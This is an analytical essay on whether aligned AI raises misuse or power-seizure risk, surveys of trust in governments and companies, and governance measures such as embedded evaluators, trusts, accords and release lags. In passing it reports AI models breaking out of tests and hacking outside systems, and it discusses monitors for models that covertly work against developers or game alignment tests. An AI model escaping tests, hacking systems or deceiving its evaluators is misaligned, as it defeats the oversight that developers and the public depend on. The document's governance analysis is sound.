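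Progress on alignment could make the dispute worse. The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a badly misaligned AI would be very hard to use for a catastrophic plan, because it would not reliably follow the plan. Alignment removes this obstacle, whatever the user's intentions. The two philosophers count both attacks by ordinary users and seizures of power by the AI's designers as misuse.

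They find the same problem in several techniques that developers already use or study:

- Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers use the same training to make models refuse such requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals.
- Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, for instance to make it more honest. The same method can make it less honest. Only designers can do this to a closed model, but anyone can do it to an open one.
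- Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct its goals. People who can correct its goals can also replace them with worse ones.

They also distinguish an AI that shares its makers' goals today from one that keeps adopting whatever goals its makers come to have. If a decent leader later became a tyrant, the first might refuse to help but the second would keep helping, so trusting the leader would mean trusting whatever they might become. Sutskever and Brockman had the same worry about Musk in 2017.

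Alignment need not lead to disaster, because an AI could in principle serve everyone's interests, not just its owners', or oppose misuse so firmly that nobody could redirect it. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential alignment techniques probably do raise the risk of misuse in practice, though they admit the question is speculative.

Ines and Tom agree about how likely alignment is to work, but they could end up further apart after an alignment breakthrough that both wanted. Suppose one developer builds the first superhuman AI. Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will use it to seize power if it is aligned, and Tom puts the chance at 5%. If alignment has a 10% chance of working, their estimates of a seizure are 3% and 0.5%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If alignment has a 90% chance of working, the estimates are 27% and 4.5%, and the gap grows to 22.5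 points.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would therefore put more effort into measures that reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers and letting outsiders assess a model before its release. They do not include publishing a model's weights, because although this helps independent researchers study alignment, they expect it will sometimes lower one risk while raising the other.

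## What surveys show about trust and the ranking of risks

Musk, Alexander, Kokotajlo and Buterin build AI or write about it, and have had years to form their views. If trust also divides other experts and ordinary voters, it could explain much more than an argument among a few dozen people like them, and surveys should show some sign of that division.

### How 272 experts rated misuse and concentrated power

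*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they can change their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Nearly 80% lived in North America or Europe, and only nine worked for a leading AI company.

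For each of the study's 24 risks, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the five probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts made these estimates twice, first assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations took affordable ones.

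| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap so much that the order of the three risks means little. As a group, the experts feared misuse and concentrated power about equally. They expected affordable precautions to help most with competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to avoid falling behind. Someone who mainly fears such a race could support either wide or controlled access.

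Experts' average estimates for misuse and power centralisation can be equal whether or not the experts agree with each other. Both averages would be 20% if every expert gave each danger a 20% chance. They would also be 20% if half the experts gave misuse 40% and power centralisation zero, and the other half did the reverse.

The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 80 in power centralisation, so the two ratings may come largely from different people, and each group may be especially worried about its own subject. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether the experts who rated both risks tended to fear one much more than the other.

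All the experts were asked which three risks worried them most. The two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% included, and power centralisation, which 23.5% included. About half the experts named neither, or more if some chose both. Many were more worried about disinformation or about people losing a shared sense of what is true.

The categories also don't fit the dispute between Ines and Tom very well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers armies that build autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers, so an expert who distrusted only governments could give it a high rating. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen in a country where elections still worked. On the scale of harm, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion may even rank as worse than an authoritarian takeover of one country. Saeri and colleagues admit that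 the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

This breadth helps explain why the estimates are so high. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if spread evenly, whereas Righetti put the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 1.0% even with AI coaching. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Like Davidson's guess about coups, the 18% for power centralisation is a total risk, so it can't be used as x in the break-even calculation.

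The study did not measure trust. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with nearly every risk, but these ratings don't necessarily reflect confidence in them. The definition of responsibility included how much an actor contributes to the harm, so an expert could give a company the highest rating because they thought it was dangerous.

### How podcast guests argue about AI risk

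Two experts can give a danger the same rating for different reasons, so it helps to look at their arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that often covers technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on society and broke it into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision, which produced 1,943 conclusions.

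The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They also added unstated premises that a guest had apparently assumed. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover the later comparisons between guests.

For those comparisons, the models paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and identified the premises on which they contradicted each other. They then separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. On whether AI threatens humanity's existence, 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and 4% definitions. Forecasts made up only 11% of the premises, so they accounted for more than twice their share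 of the root disagreements.

One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superhuman AI forever. Their disagreement had three roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones?
- Does the long history of people finding defences against new technologies apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

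The second of these resembles Altman's 2015 argument that many AI systems would restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy objects that one failure could be final, and would presumably object just as strongly if everyone involved were decent. This pair's disagreement doesn't seem to depend on trust, which is unsurprising because it is about alignment.

The overall result fits the claim about trust only loosely. Trust, in the sense of a low estimate of risk, is a kind of forecast, and forecasts mattered a lot. But "the president will abuse AI" and "AI will improve slowly" both count as forecasts, so we can't tell from the percentages how often guests disagreed about people and how often about technology.

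Koçak and colleagues also counted how many guests made each argument about existential risk. Eight argued that the danger is human misuse rather than AI acting on its own. Seven argued that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control, and three argued that AI would help malicious people cause a catastrophe. Twelve argued that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity.

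The eight were optimists about AI itself. They denied that machines would rebel, and the misuse they had in mind included surveillance, which governments do more than anyone. Guests from the two groups could hold the same opinion of governments, so eight against seven doesn't give the size of the two camps. The three who worried about malicious people are closer to Tom, but three are too few to support any conclusion. Open models hardly came up in these arguments. One guest warned that publishing advanced AI too early could be catastrophic, and another thought open source and competition would stop anyone from dominating.

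How often each topic came up is more informative. Across the whole podcast, 138 conclusions concerned concentrated corporate and state power, 101 of them pessimistic. Only 23 concerned cybersecurity and 16 concerned biological weapons. Fridman's guests evidently talk about concentrated power far more than about attacks, but Fridman chooses the guests and questions, and many of the interviews took place before AI was much use to hackers. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, jobs and human relationships, but not on power. Running the same comparison on the 138 conclusions about power would come closer to testing whether trust matters.

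### Americans' confidence in government and companies

Most Americans have little confidence in either of the controllers Tom would accept, the US government and US companies. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Only 5% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", while 67% answered "not too much" or "none". For US companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly, the figures were 8% and 59%. Because 67% and 59% add up to 126%, at least 26% of Americans must have had little or no confidence in both.

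Some of these people might agree with Ines that the public should have the technology. But 63% of adults in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought too slowly. Someone who distrusts everyone in charge of AI may therefore want less of it, as the researchers at MIRI do, and may be horrified by the idea of a company publishing its most dangerous model.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares these answers with those from August 2024. It groups people who lean towards a party with that party's supporters.

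| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

A Democrat was president at the time of the first survey and a Republican at the time of the second. The reversal most likely occurred because many people judged the government by who was running it. That is partly reasonable, since a new president can change how agencies use AI, but it ignores whoever holds the office next. Confidence in companies also split along party lines, although the change of president had not changed who ran them.

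Pew finished the survey on 23 February, so the answers predate both the ban on Anthropic and the order that cut off foreign users.

### Trust across 25 countries

People elsewhere trust their own governments more. In a 25-country survey that Pew Research Center published in October 2025, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI, and a median of 32% did not. IT-Online lists trust at 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but 22% in Greece.

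Trust in other countries' governments was lower. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The median for the European Union was 53%, and 48% in countries outside it. This suggests that many people might accept control by an international body more readily than by the United States or China, although the EU includes only certain countries, and a global AI agency would have to include governments that many people dislike.

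The gap between 55% and 37% supports the idea that people can trust some controllers and not others. A Brazilian who trusts Brazil's government but not America's might want strict control at home but open weights from abroad. That person would appear to support controlled access in one survey and wide access in another. But these figures are medians across countries, so they don't show how many individuals hold that combination of views.

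Small changes in a question can also change the results a lot. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that in the 25-country survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI and 47% did not. In a February 2026 survey with different answer choices, only 25% had even "some" confidence in it. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, the figure was 31%. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports that this was the lowest of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. Opinion may have changed between these surveys, but the wording probably explains some of the difference. All of these percentages measure trust, and they can't be converted into the yearly chance of a coup.

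### Why trust and policy views might go together anyway

None of these results links people's trust to what they would do with a model like Tom and Ines's. Even a survey that found such a link could easily be misleading.

People's policy views may influence whom they trust. A programmer who earns a living from open models has a reason to want them published, and may come to think badly of the companies that want them restricted. Trust may also reflect a general mood, since someone who thinks well of America, or of AI, may answer almost any question about it favourably. In the 25-country survey, Pew Research Center found that people more excited than concerned about AI tended to have more trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate it, as did people with favourable views of each.

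Party loyalty alone could produce a connection between distrusting the government and wanting open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of one party's supporters distrust the government and 70% want open models, while in another party of equal size the figures are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that within each party, people who distrust the government are no more likely to want open models than those who trust it. Across both parties, 62% of those who distrust the government would still want open models, compared with 38% of those who trust it. A pollster who ignored party would find this 24-percentage-point gap even though trust had no effect on anyone's opinion.

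People may also have the wrong kind of trust in mind when they answer surveys. Pew Research Center's question about whether the government can regulate "effectively" mostly concerns competence, one of the four kinds of trust. Most people are probably not thinking about catastrophe either. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Far more people, 71%, expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone worried about a leaked medical record may well tell a pollster that they don't trust AI companies.

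Trust in the public is even harder to measure. Surveys often ask whether most people can be trusted, and someone who worries only about the few most dangerous people could still say yes. A study using this question might therefore find no link between trust and support for controlled access, even if fear of those few entirely determined that support.

### A survey that could test the claim

A better survey would put the dispute to people in numbers. It could include several thousand members of the public and several hundred people who work on AI safety, AI policy or open models. Everyone would read the same description of the hacking model and answer these questions:

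1. Should the developer publish its weights, sell supervised access, or hand it to your government?
2. If 100 million people could use it freely, how many would try to cause mass harm with it in a year?
3. If only the developer had it, how likely is it that the company's leaders would use it to seize lasting power within ten years? What if only your government had it? What if everyone had it?
4. Out of every 100 serious attacks, how many would defences stop, and how many more would restricted access prevent?
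5. How many deaths in one disaster would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship in your country?
6. How likely is it that advanced AI will escape human control?

Half the participants would answer the question about trust in the company at the beginning and half at the end. If people expressed less trust after voting to publish the model, the researchers would know that policy views were affecting their answers.

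The researchers would then pair people who disagreed about the model but gave similar answers about alignment. They would run the swap test on each pair's answers about trust, using the break-even calculation to see whether the preferred policies should change. They would then repeat the test for defence and for severity. They would also have to check that the calculation predicted people's actual choices before the swap. If it didn't, those choices would depend on something the survey had missed, such as Pettit's objection to being at anyone's mercy.

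An experiment could show whether trust causes the choice. A random half of the participants would read that independent inspectors could see and stop anything the company did with the model. The other half would read that nobody outside the company could see what it did. The model, the attackers and the defences would be the same for both groups, so any difference in support for publishing the model should come from trust in the company.

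The claim would be in serious doubt if participants who read about the inspectors thought a seizure of power much less likely but were just as keen to publish the model. The same is true if swapping the answers about trust changed the preferred policy in fewer than one pair in ten, while swapping the answers about defence changed it in most. A mixed result is quite possible. Trust in the public might matter while trust in the controller does not, as with the numbers for Ines and Tom.

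The main weakness of this design is that people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. Someone who says that ten users in 100 million would attempt mass harm may only mean "hardly any", but an estimate of 0.01 instead of ten could reverse the policy. The experts might answer such questions better than the public, and asking people to compare the risk with familiar rare events would help both groups.

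Pollsters could run a cheaper test by asking, before and after the next change of president, whether companies should be free to publish their most capable models. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose by 20 percentage points, while the Republican share fell by nine. If trust in government drives views on access, support for open models should have risen among Democrats compared with Republicans, but the surveys did not include this question. No change at all would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for the public. A rise would be weaker evidence for it, because voters might be copying their party's leaders.

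## Arrangements that reduce the trust required

Ines and Tom could settle part of their dispute without changing their minds about anyone's character. They could look for better evidence of how the company behaves, or agree on rules that limit the damage if it behaves badly. Someone still has to gather the evidence and enforce the rules, so these arrangements mostly replace trust in one party with trust in another. This is worthwhile if the new party has less power or is easier to check.

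### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

Banking regulators sometimes place examiners in the offices of the largest banks. In September 2026, after models from several developers had broken out of tests, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators similar access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Anthropic therefore lets METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, see the evidence and report its conclusions.

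The arrangement began in October with six METR researchers. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

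METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader category than those it had described three weeks earlier. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

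A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the removals. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that MPs could not have the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The MPs had good reason to ask, because METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR also thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. An MP who wants to know whether one company is getting far ahead has to trust METR's reading of documents that few people outside Anthropic have seen.

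METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is encouraging, though finding that the risk was low was not much of a test of METR's independence.

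Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This seems the more serious problem, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic would have to revoke that authority in public, which is some deterrent but not a legal one.

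Accountants also have agreed rules for checking a company's books, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards don't depend on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Readers of METR's November report had to rely on a judgement of this kind.

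Tom should welcome METR's presence, unless an evaluator leaked something that helped attackers. Ines would consider METR's presence a partial check, but would stop if Anthropic ended METR's access soon after an awkward finding.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman pledged. For instance, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

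Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project with a team of six.

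| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Preset categories in the October terms, but any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
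| Further limit on publishing | None announced | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

All three may tell readers when removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible if the report describes a flaw that criminals could use, but a report that appears after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

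Critics were more worried about assessors' access to employees and their messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Still, an engineer who noticed a secret loyalty in a model would be unwise to report it through a channel that included the chief executive's staff.

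The assessors' tasks are also of little use to Ines. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that helped its developer's chief executive blackmail a parliament would be following those intentions and could pass. Ines and Tom already agree about alignment, so the assessments mainly provide evidence on a subject they don't dispute. METR's study of research speed is more useful to her, because a plotter would need a large and growing lead, among other things.

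The same access could serve Ines's purposes if the assessors had different instructions. They could check whether any executive uses the newest models without monitoring, and search the training data for signs of a hidden loyalty. They would need permission to publish findings about unreleased models, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never planned to release. Under the present terms, Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so Ines has to trust that committee to act on any findings the public can't read.

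### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Evaluators can only report, so somebody else must be able to dismiss the people who run the company. In October 2026, Fortune described how this power is divided at Anthropic, based on the company's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are barred from directly owning Anthropic shares, which gives them less reason than most directors to put profit first. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their company.

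Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and all of them can do so without losing that vote. The pledge is decent evidence that they are not motivated by money, but Ines was never worried about greed. She objects, as Sutskever and Brockman did about Musk in 2017, to a structure that would let someone become a dictator if they chose to.

The structure partly deals with successors. The founders lose control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so no single heir could hold the deciding vote. The Trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it, and Ines would want to know whose consent that needs.

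She worries more that the trustees would not find out in time. A board can remove an executive who has neglected safety for a year, but it can do little about one who misuses a model over a weekend. She would want the trustees to receive METR's reports in full, as the OpenAI committee will receive Transluce's. Tom has fewer complaints, since neither impatient shareholders nor a hostile buyer could easily take over. Both should lose confidence if the founders and trustees fell out over a dangerous model and the Trust then lost some of its powers.

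### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
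- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while White House adviser Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

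Basu also notes that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make anyone act on it. Under the accord, an auditor and a board committee should also hear such warnings, but the company still chooses its auditor, and no outsider can penalise a company that ignores a warning.

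None of the four layers restricts what the company's leaders or the government may do with a model that works as intended. Tom could support the accord as a first draft of a law, until a company broke it and suffered no consequences. Ines has no reason to rely on the accord, and its vagueness might even worry her. A president who wanted to punish a company could accuse it of breaking a moral promise and threaten new export controls, regardless of what the auditor had found.

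### Limits on what officials can do

Congress could write into law the two restrictions that Anthropic wanted in its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. This would resolve much of the company's dispute with the Department of War, which objected to a supplier setting limits beyond the law. Nobody would then need to trust Amodei's judgement about those limits.

People would still have to trust officials to obey the law where the public can't watch them. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and a law would not change that. A court, congressional committee or other outside body would need to inspect records of how officials used the model. Ines might accept government use on those terms but withdraw her consent if the records turned out to be incomplete. A law that protects only Americans would also do little for a Brazilian.

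Barak's 2026 essay *All Watched Over* gives historical reasons to be wary of such powers. There were real Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was dealing with real terrorist organisations when Edward Snowden worked there. In Barak's view, people recognised only in hindsight that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. A court approved the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, but it met in secret and usually heard only the government's side.

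These examples show that a real threat doesn't justify every power a government claims to need against it, but Barak picked two powers that many people regret, so they don't show that such powers are usually a mistake. Far fewer people regret the controls that keep highly enriched uranium away from private buyers. Barak, who works on AI safety, supports safeguards but wants people to keep checking how large the risks are and whether the safeguards work. For Tom, this should mean asking what evidence would lead the government to drop each restriction.

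Judges could do some of this checking when a government wants to block a model. The June order against Fable 5 and the separate February ban on Anthropic's products both took effect without a judge's approval. Requiring a court's permission first would protect companies better, but Tom would reasonably fear a delay, especially with an open model that nobody can recall once it is out. As a compromise, an order could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 14 days unless the government shows a judge written evidence. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to produce its evidence or let them lapse.

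Judges would need help to understand that evidence. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that nearly all the people who know the most capable models well work for the developers, so a government that wants advice has to ask the companies it is regulating. A judge with no independent expert would have the same problem. Tom would turn against this procedure if judges often released models that later caused serious harm, and Ines would if they routinely accepted secret evidence.

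*AI-enabled coups* recommends training models to refuse unlawful commands, which could also restrain officials. This would help most with obviously illegal orders, such as closing the legislature, but many real cases are less clear. In 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related actions against Anthropic, so a model asked to help carry them out could not have reliably determined whether they were lawful. A developer that trained its model to refuse whenever legality was in doubt would be making decisions for an elected government.

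Models also lack the variety of human soldiers. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers to carry it out, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about one in a thousand. Ten robots running the same model will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that all ten obey is about one in two. Armies could reduce this danger by using models from several developers, provided those developers didn't copy one another's training.

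Barak argues that a model's personality, however good, can never substitute for the democratic process. The next version of a model will refuse the same requests only if whoever trains it keeps that behavior, and a government with its own copy of the weights could remove it. Ines could still support training models to refuse as an extra barrier if outsiders could test it. Tom has little reason to object unless the model refused lawful orders in an emergency.

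### Vetted users and compulsory tests

Supervised access already gives some defenders better tools than the public has, but Tom has to trust the developer to vet applicants well. The knowledge that makes scientists useful may also make them dangerous, as in the five cases that Anthropic found. A criminal can also buy access through a reseller who passed the checks, and Tom would lose faith in vetting if this became common.

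Ines has to trust the same developer not to favour its friends. Asawa and Gonzalez want public standards for this kind of access, because a researcher isn't independent if a developer chooses the topic and can end their access. Similar standards could work for defenders. A public body could publish the criteria, any hospital that met them would get access, and a refused applicant could appeal within days. This would help an ordinary hospital more than an exiled newspaper, which might not want a company or an official to know about its work. Ines could accept vetting for the newest hacking models as long as older open models stayed legal. She would withdraw her support if officials used the criteria to exclude critics, or if they excluded people by nationality, as happened in June.

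Compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models seem fairer because they apply to open and closed developers alike, but the same test result can imply different risks for open and closed models. Without filters, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests. It might be acceptable as a supervised service with filters, but if its weights were released, anyone could run it without them. A fair law would set one limit on how much real help a model may give an attacker, and require testing each model in the form attackers could obtain. Testers of an open model would therefore have to try removing its safeguards first.

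Open developers would find such a test harder to pass. That is justified if the danger is real, but a vague limit would be reason for suspicion, because large closed developers would like whoever sets it to choose one that only they can afford to meet. Ines could accept tests with published limits that a public body paid for, especially if they also covered models that companies use only internally, but not if officials could fail a model without giving reasons. Tom would accept them more readily, but he would want other measures as well, because an American law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model.

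### Asawa and Gonzalez's third path

Asawa and Gonzalez argue that safety does not require consolidated power. They propose nonprofit institutions with enough computing power and talent to study the most capable models themselves, instead of only testing what developers show them. These institutions would train researchers, advise governments, and share knowledge without always publishing model weights or a developer's most valuable secrets. They cite patents as one precedent, because inventors get temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions. They also point out that although nuclear weapons programmes were secret, independent scientists understood enough to warn the public and criticise government policy.

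A lot of useful policy falls between secrecy and unrestricted release. Kokotajlo's plan, for example, would share information about models while guarding the weights. Judges, MPs and trustees all need someone to explain the evidence who doesn't work for the company that produced it, and this is possible under either wide or controlled access.

Under Asawa and Gonzalez's proposal, the developer would still choose whether to publish a particular model's weights, and an institute that understood a dangerous model couldn't stop the company from running it. The institute could also become a target for spies, or become a new group of insiders. They concede that some developers began with similar public-spirited aims and changed when they needed money. They hope that permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists would keep the institute from doing the same, but a researcher whose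 budget comes partly from AI companies and partly from the government may hesitate to criticise either.

Tom could support such an institute as long as it kept dangerous details secure, and Ines could support it as long as its researchers were free to publish warnings that their funders disliked. They would agree about much more than they do now, but would still disagree about the weights.

### What a lag of four to seven months permits

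AISI estimated in July 2026 that a developer that keeps its hacking model closed gives defenders four to seven months before the public has a similar model. How much defenders can do in that time depends on how soon they start and how fast they work.

Suppose the model finds a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and the supplier fixes it at once. If half of the remaining hospitals install the fix each month, about 63 are still vulnerable after four months and eight after seven. If half of the remaining hospitals install it every three months instead, about 400 are still vulnerable after four months and 200 after seven. If vetting delays the supplier's access to the model by two months, 250 hospitals are still vulnerable after four months at the faster rate, instead of 63.

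In the original break-even calculation, misuse under wide access carries a risk of 1% a year. A six-month delay gives a one-time reduction of about half a percentage point. If defenders use those months to make half of later attacks fail, they avoid another half a point every year afterward. Most of the value of a temporary restriction therefore comes from the repairs defenders make during it, and a developer that withholds a model without helping them gets only the one-time reduction.

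Months are also an imperfect measure of the gap. If closed developers now improve their models twice as fast as before, a lag of four to seven months covers as much progress as eight to fourteen months once did. Defenders would still have better tools for only four to seven months, but the public would be further behind the few people who hold the newest models. Open developers may speed up as well.

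The estimate covers only hacking. Delaying the publication of a model with dangerous biological skills by a few months is less likely to give defenders enough time, because a vaccine can take years to produce and distribute. Checks on DNA orders, which don't depend on keeping models secret, matter more for biological threats.

For hacking, the time open models take to catch up could set an end date that neither the company nor the president chooses. A law could let a developer restrict a new model until independent testers find an open model about as capable, or for one year, whichever comes first. Tom gives up little by agreeing, because once an open model catches up, attackers can use it anyway. He would have reason to withdraw his support if the lag shrank to a few weeks, because hospitals couldn't install their fixes in time. Ines gets a restriction that expires, but she would need the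 one-year limit as well as the test, because without the limit a government could ban open models so that none ever caught up.
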